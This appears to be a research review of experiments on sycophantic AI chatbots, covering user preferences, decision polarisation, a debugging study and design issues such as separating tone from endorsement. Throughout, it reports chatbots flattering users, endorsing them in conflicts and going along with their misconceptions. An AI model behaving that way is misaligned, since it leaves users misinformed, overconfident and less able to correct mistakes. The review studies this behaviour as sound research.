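| Disagreed | 3.80 | 6.80 | 3.00 |
| Agreed | 5.12 | 8.00 | 2.88 |
| Effect of agreement | 1.32 | 1.20 | |

Listening unsurprisingly had a large effect, since participants picked conversations to fit the instructions. More interestingly, they rated someone who had agreed with them as a better listener, even when the instructions asked for the same quality of listening.

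In a live experiment, 205 students spent eight minutes on Zoom telling a research assistant their opinion of a student employment policy. In one condition, the research assistant summed up the student's view, disagreed with it and invited the student to continue. In the other two conditions, the research assistant listened neutrally without summing up, and briefly agreed or disagreed.

Students felt better listened to by the attentive critic than by the neutral supporter, by 1.20 points (0.70 to 1.70), and they left in a better mood. With a neutral listener, agreement made no detectable difference to how well students felt the assistant had listened. Saluk and colleagues did not test attentive listening with agreement, the combination most like a sycophantic chatbot. Their experiment shows that people can feel heard by someone who disagrees, but not how much more heard they would feel if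 the same attentive person agreed.

Ren and Schaumberg (2024) are more pessimistic in *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*. In 11 studies with 3,396 adults, people consistently judged listeners who disagreed with them to be worse listeners, even when those listeners behaved the same way as the ones who agreed. Ren and Schaumberg argue that people believe their own views are correct, so they infer that anyone who disagrees wasn't listening properly.

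The Psychologist describes one exception, in which listeners expressed respect for the speaker's perspective and explained in general terms why they disagreed. Speakers thought these listeners had listened well, but also took the respectful manner as a sign of partial agreement.

Agreement therefore probably contributes to feeling understood, though attentive listening can contribute a lot without it. The exception also suggests a problem for anyone building a chatbot that supports users without endorsing them. A user might take "It makes sense that the argument upset you" to mean "You were right". Researchers testing such a chatbot would need to ask participants what verdict they think it gave.

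In the live conversations reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, both versions of the AI were instructed to acknowledge feelings, but people were more willing to return to the endorsing one. This suggests that endorsement appeals to people beyond the emotional validation that comes with it. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made political conversations more enjoyable, but their validating chatbots also took the user's side, so agreement may have contributed to the effect.

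People can also become less keen to return without feeling less understood. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, or by 0.11 if it also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Neither version detectably changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, or how right they thought they had been.

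If feeling understood were the only reason to return, the banner should have affected both ratings or neither. But the effects are small, and the published analysis does not test whether the banner affected one rating more than the other. The questionnaire also combines feeling understood, seen, accepted and cared for with feeling validated and affirmed, so a high score could mean that the chatbot grasped the user's situation or only that it took the user's side.

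### More deference, similar ratings

Naveed and Fain found no sign that a more deferential chatbot was more popular in policy discussions with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. It should have been if people liked chatbots for agreeing. The table summarises the researchers' instructions to each version.

| Version | How to treat the user's claims | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Correct mistakes directly, and hold a position unless the user gives a real reason to change it | Direct and respectful, brief, no unnecessary praise |
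| Unprompted | No instructions | No instructions |
| Mildly sycophantic | Begin with agreement, raise concerns gently, and revise towards the user's view if the user objects | Warm, validating and supportive |
| Strongly sycophantic | Agree despite any doubts, never say that the user is wrong, and back down if the user objects | Warm, validating, agreeable and supportive |

Tone and deference change together in these prompts. No version combines a warm tone with holding its position, or a plain tone with deferring to the user. The objective version was also told to be brief, and brevity could itself seem cold.

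Participants rated the objective version lower than each of the other three, by 0.71 to 0.81 points out of 5 for respect and by 0.47 to 0.64 points for satisfaction. For respect, they rated whether the chatbot "treated my viewpoint respectfully", so they could have given a low rating because it disagreed with them or because it did so bluntly. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, so the lower ratings do not seem to reflect greater pressure to change their minds.

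Neither sycophantic version did better than the unprompted model, but comparing the two is useful because they validated users equally often in automated tests and differed in how much they deferred. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the mild version ended up with the right answer 45% of the time and the strong version only 9%. The strong version also told both sides of the same dispute that they were not at fault in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the mild version.

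Despite this, the published estimates imply that the strong version scored only about 0.10 points higher for respect and 0.05 higher for satisfaction. This fits the idea that people like validation but don't much reward extra deference. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were so small that the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The mild version also began by agreeing, and participants may never have pushed hard enough in a short discussion of plastics or the working week to find out how easily it would give in.

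In a second study, Naveed and Fain asked 198 other people to write two emails, one about a wrong delivery of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, and revised the draft themselves. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points, and final quality did not differ detectably between the versions.

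People who received objective feedback added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those who received mildly sycophantic feedback, but the extra writing did not measurably improve the result. Some participants may have found the task easy, since 64% described their written English as advanced. The results therefore tell us little about how much sycophantic feedback would harm someone working on a harder task.

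The policy study also roughly measured behaviour, since participants could decide, within limits, how long to talk. They rated the objective version lower but did not have shorter conversations with it. They averaged 3.6 exchanges per discussion with the objective version and 3.3 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that was not significant. However, the instructions asked for at least four exchanges and capped discussions at seven, so participants had little room to show which chatbot they preferred talking to.

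## Does sycophantic advice distort decisions and task results?

Sycophantic advice can distort decisions and task results, but an ordinary degree of sycophancy does not always do so. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann found that an AI that mostly took people's side still moved their choices away from their first inclination, apparently because it also gave them useful information. But in a much smaller debugging experiment, students made almost no progress when their chatbot went along with their mistaken ideas.

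### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 people in the United States and gave each ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. Some decisions have a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depend on preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30.

For each decision, participants read the description, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked to an AI for about three minutes. The AI had two versions, and the same person could get different versions in different tasks. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, were instructed to be friendly and brief, and received the participant's leaning in a pre-written opening message. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help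 participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 possible considerations, such as "the task can feel a little boring", and had a language model mark which ones the AI raised in each conversation.

| | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting considerations that the AI raised | 40% | 45% |
| Opposing considerations that the AI raised | 26% | 15% |
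| Supporting share of the considerations raised | 62% | 77% |

The first two rows are calculated from the published regression coefficients. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the ordinary AI as 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supports the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version as 59 points more likely. Those figures add together two gaps, one for considerations favouring each option, so the gap for a typical consideration is about half as large, at 14 points for the ordinary AI and 29 for the more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic AI was still about twice as one-sided, but the ordinary AI gave people a fair amount of opposing material.

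The flattery in the experiment was also mild. On a scale where 1 is very critical, 5 is neutral and 9 is very flattering, research assistants rated the ordinary AI 5.4 on average, and the extra instruction added 0.7. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about gushing praise. It is more informative about everyday chatbots, because the ordinary AI was at least as one-sided as most of the 54 other models the researchers tested with the same opening messages.

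### Measuring polarisation

In one task, participants chose how many counting jobs to take on, from 0 to 20, at 25 cents each. They first said whether they were leaning towards more jobs or fewer. Polarisation is the gap between the average choices of these two groups. The gap widens if talking to an AI moves people further in the direction they already favoured.

The averages below are invented, with a standard deviation of 6 jobs, but the changes are close to the real averages across all 30 tasks.

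| | No chat | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards more jobs | 14.0 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Leaning towards fewer jobs | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Gap | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Change in gap, in jobs | | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Change in gap, in standard deviations | | −0.20 | −0.03 |

Conlon and Schwardmann estimate the change with a regression:

Choice = a + b0·up + b1·chat·up + b2·chat·down

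The variables "up" and "down" equal 1 for people leaning towards the higher and lower option, respectively, and "chat" equals 1 for people who talked to the AI. The change in polarisation is b1 − b2, which for the ordinary AI in the example is −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2 jobs.

Across the real tasks, the ordinary AI lowered the choices of people who initially leaned high by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of people who leaned low by 0.10. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 (0.15 to 0.28), or about a fifth of its size without a chat. The more sycophantic AI did not detectably change the gap (−0.03; −0.10 to 0.04). The two versions differed significantly, so sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leanings, but not enough to polarise their choices compared with no chat.

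Two of the published conversations about the counting jobs show how the versions differed. The ordinary AI told a participant who was leaning towards more jobs that more jobs meant more money, but also that repetitive work can feel longer than expected and that 20 tables would take perhaps 20 to 40 minutes for $5. This participant chose 10 jobs. The more sycophantic AI told another participant, who was leaning towards fewer, that this "sounds sensible", and gave no reason to do more. That participant chose 4.

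Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic AI similar to ChatGPT would affect polarisation. About 82% predicted an increase, and only 10% predicted a decrease as large as the real one. Six experts correctly predicted both that the AI would reduce polarisation and that more sycophancy would weaken the reduction.

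The size of the average effect depends partly on three yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Anyone who changes their mind on a yes-or-no decision has to move towards the other group, so even random changes narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced these decisions with ratings of people's certainty about them, the overall effect shrank to −0.13 but remained significant.

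Lower polarisation also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. If someone has good reasons for leaning towards giving a stranger $2, an AI chat that moves them to $1.50 may not improve the decision.

### Accuracy, confidence and demand

Seven of the tasks have a correct answer, so the researchers could check whether the AI helped. The next table compares results with each version to results without a chat, in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between people and between tasks.

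| Outcome | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation of choices | −0.21 (−0.28 to −0.14) | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.04) |
| Size of errors, where there is a correct answer | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.03) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.05) |
| Certainty about the choice, where there is a correct answer | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.23) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.26) |
| Certainty about the choice, in other tasks | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.16) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
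| Polarisation of confidence in the initial leaning | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.02) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.19) |

The ordinary AI made people more accurate, which supports Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation that its replies contained enough useful information to outweigh their slant. Someone leaning towards an option has probably neglected some of the reasons against it, so one opposing consideration may count for more than several supporting ones. The more sycophantic AI may have helped less, but the evidence for a difference in accuracy is weak (p = .09, or .54 without the adjustment).

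Two other explanations fit the data poorly. If people had been reacting against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic AI should have moved them further from their leanings, but it moved them less. Extra time to think doesn't explain the effect either, because the AI did not reduce polarisation more in tasks where people took longer.

Conlon and Schwardmann also take the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the ordinary AI informative. This is less convincing because, in tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic AI raised certainty more while offering fewer opposing considerations. Some of the certainty could have come from reassurance.

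The most worrying result in the study is in the last row of the table. After using the more sycophantic AI, people were more confident that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured, even though their choices were no more polarised.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic AI, however. After each chat, they said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and about 65% wanted the same one. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic AI (p < .10), which people also found slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Participants knew their answer might count, but the incentive was weak because the researchers carried out one of these choices for only 1% of them. Both AIs also took the user's side, so the result does not contradict the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that most people preferred a sycophantic chatbot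 to neutral and challenging ones. As in Naveed and Fain's study, people seem to gain little from sycophancy beyond the usual amount.

### Arguments, agreement and flattery

The extra instruction made the AI's arguments more one-sided, its replies more agreeable and its language more flattering, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of these changes alone. But the three also varied from one conversation to the next, and in an appendix Conlon and Schwardmann relate each of them to choices while holding the other two constant.

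The figures below show how much wider the gap between the two leanings was when a feature was stronger, apparently by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the AI's replies | All chats | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting share of considerations | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.34) | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.41) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) |
| Agreement | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.18) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.22) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19) |
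| Flattery | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.10) | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.25) |

The balance of arguments predicts choices best, followed by agreement with the user. Flattery has little relation to choices overall, but it is related to them in the more sycophantic chats, which contained more flattery. This fits the evidence on political opinions, where one-sided facts also seemed to matter more than validation.

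These are correlations, and participants influenced what the AI wrote. Someone who argues firmly for keeping their money in savings will probably receive more support for doing so, and would probably have kept more in savings anyway. The researchers tried to limit this problem by rating only the AI's first reply to the ready-made opening message. Tasks with more one-sided first replies still showed less depolarisation, but so did tasks with more agreeable or more flattering ones, and this check did not separate the three. The appendix gives reason to suspect that the arguments cause the effect, but it doesn't prove that flattery is harmless.

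### Novices with a wrong idea

Sycophancy did much more damage when people needed correcting. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with only a basic knowledge of machine learning to debug two models, programs that learn from data to make predictions. One predicted who had a high income and the other predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each, such as training the income model on data with ten times as many people in one income group as in the other.

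Each student wrote down some guesses about what was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the model with a chatbot's help. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one model and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order. For both chatbots, another language model compared the student's message with the solutions and gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the student's ideas, while the other, which had no such instructions, tended to correct them.

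The less sycophantic chatbot was still friendly. In the researchers' example, it answers a misconceived question with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions", while the sycophantic one calls the same idea "well-founded". The main difference was whether the chatbot told the student that the idea was wrong and what to try instead.

| | Highly sycophantic | Less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
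| Improvement in the model, where 100% means fixing everything | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of the work spent relying on unhelpful advice | 47.4% | About 3% |

Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often and asked them similar numbers of questions based on misconceptions, but the responses they got differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken theory, received code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several more turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

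Bo and colleagues also tested beliefs by having students rate 12 statements about the model from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after each chat. Students' wrong beliefs improved significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. The paper describes this as reinforcing misconceptions, but the results also fit a milder description, that the sycophantic chatbot left misconceptions uncorrected. The sycophantic chatbot also didn't make the models significantly worse than they were at the start.

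Most students did not recognise the sycophancy. When an interviewer asked whether the chatbots had differed, 12 of the 24 noticed nothing and another 5 mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone. The other 7 described a difference related to agreement. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. Students felt they had improved the model more with the less sycophantic chatbot, and that it had offered more alternative ideas, but some blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because they had asked it poor questions.

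The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of everyday sycophancy. The less sycophantic chatbot was unusually good at correcting people because it had a list of their misconceptions, which few chatbots receive. The researchers also encouraged students to state their guesses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with. Every student used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether sycophantic help was worse than none.

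Sycophantic advice from an ordinary chatbot may also distort decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then after talking to GPT-4o, which did not have the experts' answers. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, the AI's recommendations contained about 0.26 more wrong items. The more of a person's own errors the advice repeated, the less accurate their final ranking was. However, the researchers did not vary sycophancy, and they note that a language model may repeat items merely because they are already in the conversation.

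### Why personal conflicts look different

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, endorsement made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. These results differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's partly because the study compared endorsement with criticism rather than with no conversation. When Conlon and Schwardmann's two AIs are compared with each other, the more sycophantic one also leaves people closer to where they started.

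The information in the replies probably explains much of the rest. An AI that agrees with the user can still work out an hourly wage or explain a tax bracket, and that information is useful whatever the tone. It has few such facts to offer about a quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues' instructions to the endorsing AI allowed it to say little else that might change the user's mind.

The debugging experiment also supports this explanation, although its result looks very different. Useful information can outweigh agreement only if the AI includes it, and the sycophantic chatbot mostly left out the correction that students needed. Similarly, in the number game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the unprompted chatbot's examples were all true but seldom exposed a wrong guess.

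Personal stakes are a less satisfactory explanation. The students had no personal attachment to a model of wine quality, yet sycophancy still hurt their work. Cheng and colleagues also found larger effects for imagined conflicts than for participants' own, the reverse of what this explanation predicts. Still, people might plausibly welcome approval more eagerly when their character is in question, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters of identity or self-image. Their moral tasks, such as sharing money, come closest to this. In those tasks, the ordinary AI changed polarisation by −0.07 (−0.21 to 0.07) and the more sycophantic one by 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22). Neither figure differs significantly from the one for the other tasks, but the intervals do not rule out a modest polarising effect.

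Financial stakes might also matter. Participants lose no money by saying they won't apologise, but a bad investment or a wrong tax estimate could reduce their bonus. Incentives don't fully protect people from bad advice, though. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned money, participants asked for advice less and answered more accurately, but access to the AI still made them much less willing to admit they didn't know. Bo and colleagues paid their students a flat fee, so their experiment doesn't show whether a reward for success would have made the students more careful.

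The studies also measure different things. Perceived rightness is closer to confidence in one's initial leaning than to a choice about money, and the more sycophantic AI did polarise that confidence, so on this measure the two sets of results agree better than the headlines suggest. But the distinction between confidence and choice can't explain all of the disagreement, because endorsement also changed behaviour in the imagined conflicts. Fewer people apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person.

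## What can these experiments separate, and what stays mixed?

Only two of the main experiments varied tone and endorsement independently: study 2a in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars. In the last column of the table, "yes" means the study included all four combinations of tone and endorsement.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Comparison | Main outcomes | Crossed? |
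|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, study 2a | Verdict, with its reasons and praise; warm or neutral style | Conflict | Criticism | Perceived rightness, repair intention, trust | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, study 3 | Verdict | Instructions on tone and empathy | Criticism | The same, for real conflicts | No |
| Sun and Wang | Stance, with evidence; praise, with warmth and informality | Topic, source material | Balanced chatbot | Perceived authenticity, trust | Yes |
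| Rathje and colleagues, third experiment | Siding with or against the user; facts or no facts | Political topics | Disagreeable chatbot | Extremity, certainty, enjoyment | No |
| Batista and Griffiths | Number sequences | Task and hidden rule | Random or disconfirming sequences | Discovery, confidence | No |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | One instruction to build confidence in the user's leaning | Tasks, opening messages, other instructions | Ordinary AI; no chat | Choices, errors, certainty | No |
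| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Affirmation as a whole | Model, instructions on tone | Neutral or challenging chatbot; no chatbot | Preferred source of advice, social satisfaction | No |
| Naveed and Fain | Agreement, validation and tone together | Model, tasks | Unprompted or objective version | Ratings, opinions, emails | No |
| Yu and Rau | Tone and support together, in five levels | Conflicts | Lower levels of validation | Trust, competence, warmth | No |
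| Bo and colleagues | Going along with misconceptions or not | Debugging tasks | Less sycophantic chatbot | Improvement in the model, beliefs | No |

Some of these researchers were not trying to separate tone from endorsement, so a "no" isn't necessarily a flaw. But even the two crossed designs did not fully separate the features.

### Endorsement inside the praise

One of Sun and Wang's example compliments, "You're absolutely right!", is itself an endorsement. They also told their neutral chatbots to avoid "subjective validation", which discourages endorsement even in the chatbot that was supposed to support the user's opinion. A complimentary chatbot therefore probably endorsed the user more than a neutral one with the same stance.

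Leakage like this can make tone appear to have an effect when it has none. The invented numbers below show the amount of endorsement in each chatbot's replies, from 0 to 1.

| | Balanced | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Complimentary | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If each unit of endorsement raises some outcome by one point, and warmth and praise have no effect, the differences in the outcome will match the endorsement differences in the table. Compliments will appear to raise the outcome by 0.3 points with the balanced chatbot and 0.2 with the adapting one. Endorsement alone will therefore produce both a main effect of compliments of 0.25 and an interaction of −0.1.

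A manipulation check shows whether participants noticed what the researchers meant to vary. For theirs, Sun and Wang averaged ratings of how encouraging, affirmative, warm, friendly, complimentary and polite the chatbot was. The complimentary chatbots scored 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81, a difference of only 0.16 on a seven-point scale. In a pretest with 98 people, the difference had been 0.70.

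The published statistics for this check are inconsistent. Each average has a standard error of 0.11, so the standard error of the difference should be about 0.16, and a difference of 0.16 would be far from significant. Sun and Wang report F = 6.39 and p = .012, which would require a difference of about 0.39. At least one of the figures must be wrong, but even 0.39 would be much smaller than the difference in the pretest.

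The check also can't show whether people noticed agreement or praise, because "affirmative" could describe agreement and "complimentary" describes praise. Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral style may have mixed neutrality with formality, and suggest measuring formality, warmth and praise separately. It would also help to ask participants what verdict the chatbot gave, and to report how each feature affected every check. If compliments changed the perceived verdict, they conveyed endorsement as well as praise.

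Leakage between substance and tone is hard to avoid when a language model writes the replies, because the tone can change even when the instructions on tone stay the same. Conlon and Schwardmann's single extra instruction significantly increased the share of supporting arguments in 25 of the 30 tasks, and made the replies more agreeable and more flattering in all 30.

### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the 2025 preprint's example, someone writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the AI offers suggestions without questioning X. In the part of the research that measured how often AI models endorse users, human annotators could reliably tell explicit approval from explicit disapproval, but not implicit approval from neutrality.

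Conlon and Schwardmann object that the comparison was with an "anti-sycophantic" AI, so the study does not show what happens to people who use no AI at all. In study 3, participants rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after endorsement and 4.2 after criticism. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves at 5.1, endorsement added only 0.1 points and criticism removed 0.9. If they would have rated themselves at 4.3, endorsement added 0.9 points and criticism removed only 0.1. Participants did not rate themselves before the conversation, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement.

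The comparison condition determines which question an experiment can answer. Comparing with a group without AI shows whether people would have been better off not asking. Comparing with a critical reply shows how much people's responses depend on the AI's verdict. Comparing with a neutral reply comes closest to showing what would happen if a developer removed the endorsement without replacing it, but only if readers see the reply as neutral.

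The control conditions also differ. Conlon and Schwardmann's control participants went straight to their decision, whereas Rathje and colleagues had theirs talk to a chatbot about dogs and cats. The conversation about pets controls for the time spent chatting and for any effect of chatting on mood. Going straight to the decision is closer to what people would do without an AI.

### What a null result can rule out

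In study 2a, tone had no significant effect on perceived rightness, either on average or in combination with endorsement. The less precise the estimates are, the larger the effect of tone that the study could have missed.

Let N be the total number of participants, divided equally between four kinds of reply, and let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings within each group. A main effect compares two halves of the sample, and the interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on two quarters of it:

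Standard error of a main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Standard error of the interaction = √(4 · σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The published interval for endorsement in the neutral style, 1.75 to 2.39, implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With N = 804, that gives standard errors of 0.113 for a main effect and 0.226 for the interaction.

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). The smallest effects that study 2a could detect with 80% power were therefore about 0.32 points for the main effect of tone and 0.63 for the interaction. An interaction of 0.63 would be nearly a third as large as the effect of endorsement.

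The preprint gives a smaller target effect of 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.16 points. With 804 people, the study had about a 29% chance of detecting a main effect that small and about an 11% chance of detecting an interaction. The preprint mentions 800 participants "in each condition". If that meant 800 for each of the four kinds of reply, the sample would have been about right for a main effect, but the study would have needed 3,200 people.

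Sun and Wang planned for what statisticians call a medium-sized interaction (f = 0.25). In a 2×2 design, an interaction of that size changes the effect of one feature by a full standard deviation when the other is present, or about 1.4 points on their authenticity scale. With 224 participants, they had 80% power to detect an interaction of about 1.1 points. The one they found was smaller, at 0.86 points, and may well be an overestimate, because a study with limited power tends to reach significance only when chance has made the effect look larger.

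Equivalence testing can show that an effect is small, which a non-significant result alone cannot do. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is below the margin and one to show that it is above minus the margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

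Applying this to perceived rightness in study 2a, with the published coefficients and the standard errors above, gives the following results. A margin of 0.4 points is about a fifth of the endorsement effect.

| | Estimate | 90% interval | Within ±0.2? | Within ±0.4? | Within ±0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of tone | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction of tone and endorsement | −0.07 | −0.44 to 0.31 | No | No | Yes |

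The main effect of tone is therefore small compared with the effect of endorsement. The interaction between the two narrowly fails the equivalence test at 0.4 points, but only because warmth might weaken the effect of endorsement by that much. Checking only whether warmth strengthens that effect requires just one of the two one-sided tests, which rules out an increase of more than about 0.31 points.

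These margins are illustrations chosen after the results were known, so they carry less weight than preregistered margins. The choice of margin matters a great deal, as the very wide one in Batista and Griffiths's number game shows.

### Feelings that nobody assigned

The mediation analyses in these studies rely on correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign feelings such as social presence. In a made-up example, compliments raise social presence by 0.5 points, but social presence has no effect on trust. Half of the participants are enthusiastic about technology, and they rate both presence and trust one point higher than everyone else does. If presence ratings have a variance of 1 among people who used the same chatbot, each additional point of presence will go with 0.25 more points of trust. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.25, as a mediation analysis does, gives an estimate that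 compliments raised trust by 0.125 points through social presence, when the true figure is zero. Recruiting more people would narrow the margin of error but would not remove this bias.

Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm if they measure it. Sun and Wang adjusted for participants' familiarity with language models, their attitude to AI and how much self-driving cars mattered to them. But they couldn't adjust for everything that happened in the conversation, such as one unusually good answer.

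Experimenters can sometimes vary the supposed cause directly. Cheng and colleagues did this for trust in study 2b, where labelling a reply as human raised trust but did not detectably change perceived rightness. This is better evidence than a mediation analysis would provide about whether trust makes people accept a verdict, although the label may have changed other impressions too. Feeling understood is harder to vary on its own, since almost anything a chatbot does to increase it could also affect people in other ways.

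### Intentions after one conversation

Most of the outcomes, including repair intention and the intention to keep using a chatbot, are ratings that participants gave immediately after one reply or conversation.

Some studies did measure behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made choices with real consequences: anyone who chose to do ten counting jobs then had to do them. Bo and colleagues measured how much students improved a model. But neither study varied tone and endorsement independently, so the best evidence about behaviour comes from designs that are poor at separating the two.

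Testing whether people really apologise raises an ethical problem. At the end of study 3, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the AI's stance had been assigned for the experiment and was not an actual judgment of them. To measure whether the endorsement affected apologies a week later, researchers would have to delay this explanation, leaving some people with an unwarranted judgment about a real relationship. Explaining immediately would protect participants but could remove the effect.

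Single-exposure experiments also can't test whether warmth makes people use a chatbot more often. If it does, and each visit brings another endorsement, warmth could increase the total harm without changing the effect of any one reply. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues would not have detected this, because it set the number of conversations in advance. To test it, researchers would need to let participants decide how often to return.

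### Two endings to the same reply

A cleaner way to vary endorsement is to write a single reply with two endings. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) did this in *FIGS* to test automatic methods of scoring sycophancy. FIGS is a benchmark that separately scores whether an AI's judgments follow the evidence and how well it acknowledges the user's feelings.

The researchers took 50 messages from people seeking advice, including 20 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Luna write two replies to each message from this template:

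Reply A = opening + reasoning + warranted conclusion

Reply B = opening + reasoning + endorsing conclusion

The two replies share the same warm opening sentence, which acknowledges the user's situation, and the same two or three sentences of reasoning about what the facts suggest and which trade-off matters. Because this text is the same and every reply is 90 to 140 words long, neither warmth nor length should explain a difference between them.

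The emotional validation test from *Social Sycophancy* did not distinguish warranted replies from endorsing ones in these pairs. It flagged all 50 warranted replies and 96% of the endorsing ones, because both kinds opened warmly. The FIGS scorer, also a language model, flagged none of the warranted replies and 96% of the endorsing ones. Nobody has yet measured how users react to the pairs.

In study 2a, the critical reply gave different reasons as well as a different verdict, so a difference in perceived rightness could have come from either. The template would remove this ambiguity by keeping the reasons the same. But reasoning that clearly supports one verdict will look odd before the other. A user study would need reasoning that could plausibly lead to either verdict, and a pretest to check that both versions make sense.

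The replies would also need editing. In one example, parents would not let the grandparents hold their newborn because the grandparents had refused flu shots. The endorsing reply calls the user "an incredible parent" and "more responsible than anyone in your family", while the warranted reply does not praise the user. These pairs therefore separate endorsement from the warmth of the opening, but not from flattery.

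Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote replies to the same 50 messages in six styles. Replies in five of the styles, such as warm, cold and directive, gave the warranted conclusion, while those in the sixth combined endorsement with flattery. They wrote no replies with plain endorsement, which a user study would need to test whether people accept endorsement more readily without compliments.

Using many conflicts also makes the result depend less on the particular conflicts chosen. Study 2a used only four, and the effect of a warm tone could depend on the conflict or on how well the model rewrote a particular reply. If the interaction between tone and endorsement varies across conflicts with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, using four conflicts adds a standard error of 0.15, however many people take part. With 40 conflicts, it adds about 0.05.

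### An experiment with users

Researchers can extend the template to vary endorsement, warmth and praise independently. For the quarrel about the cancelled house move, the parts might look like this.

| Part | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "Hey, I'm really glad you told me about this." | "This is an assessment of the quarrel." |
| Praise | "Your description is excellent." | "Your description covers the main events." |
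| Reasoning, always the same | "You wanted an evening at home and gave an hour's notice. Your friend was relying on your help." | The same |
| Endorsement | "On balance, cancelling was reasonable." | "On balance, cancelling was unfair." |

Combining the versions gives eight replies. The praise is only for the description, so that it doesn't endorse what the user did. This makes it weaker than much of the flattery in real conversations, so a null result would apply only to praise of this kind.

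Two more groups would help show how much of the difference in effect between approving and critical replies comes from approval and how much from criticism. One group would read a plain reply with the same reasoning that ends "With only one side of the story, it isn't possible to say who was in the wrong." The other would read about the conflict but receive no reply.

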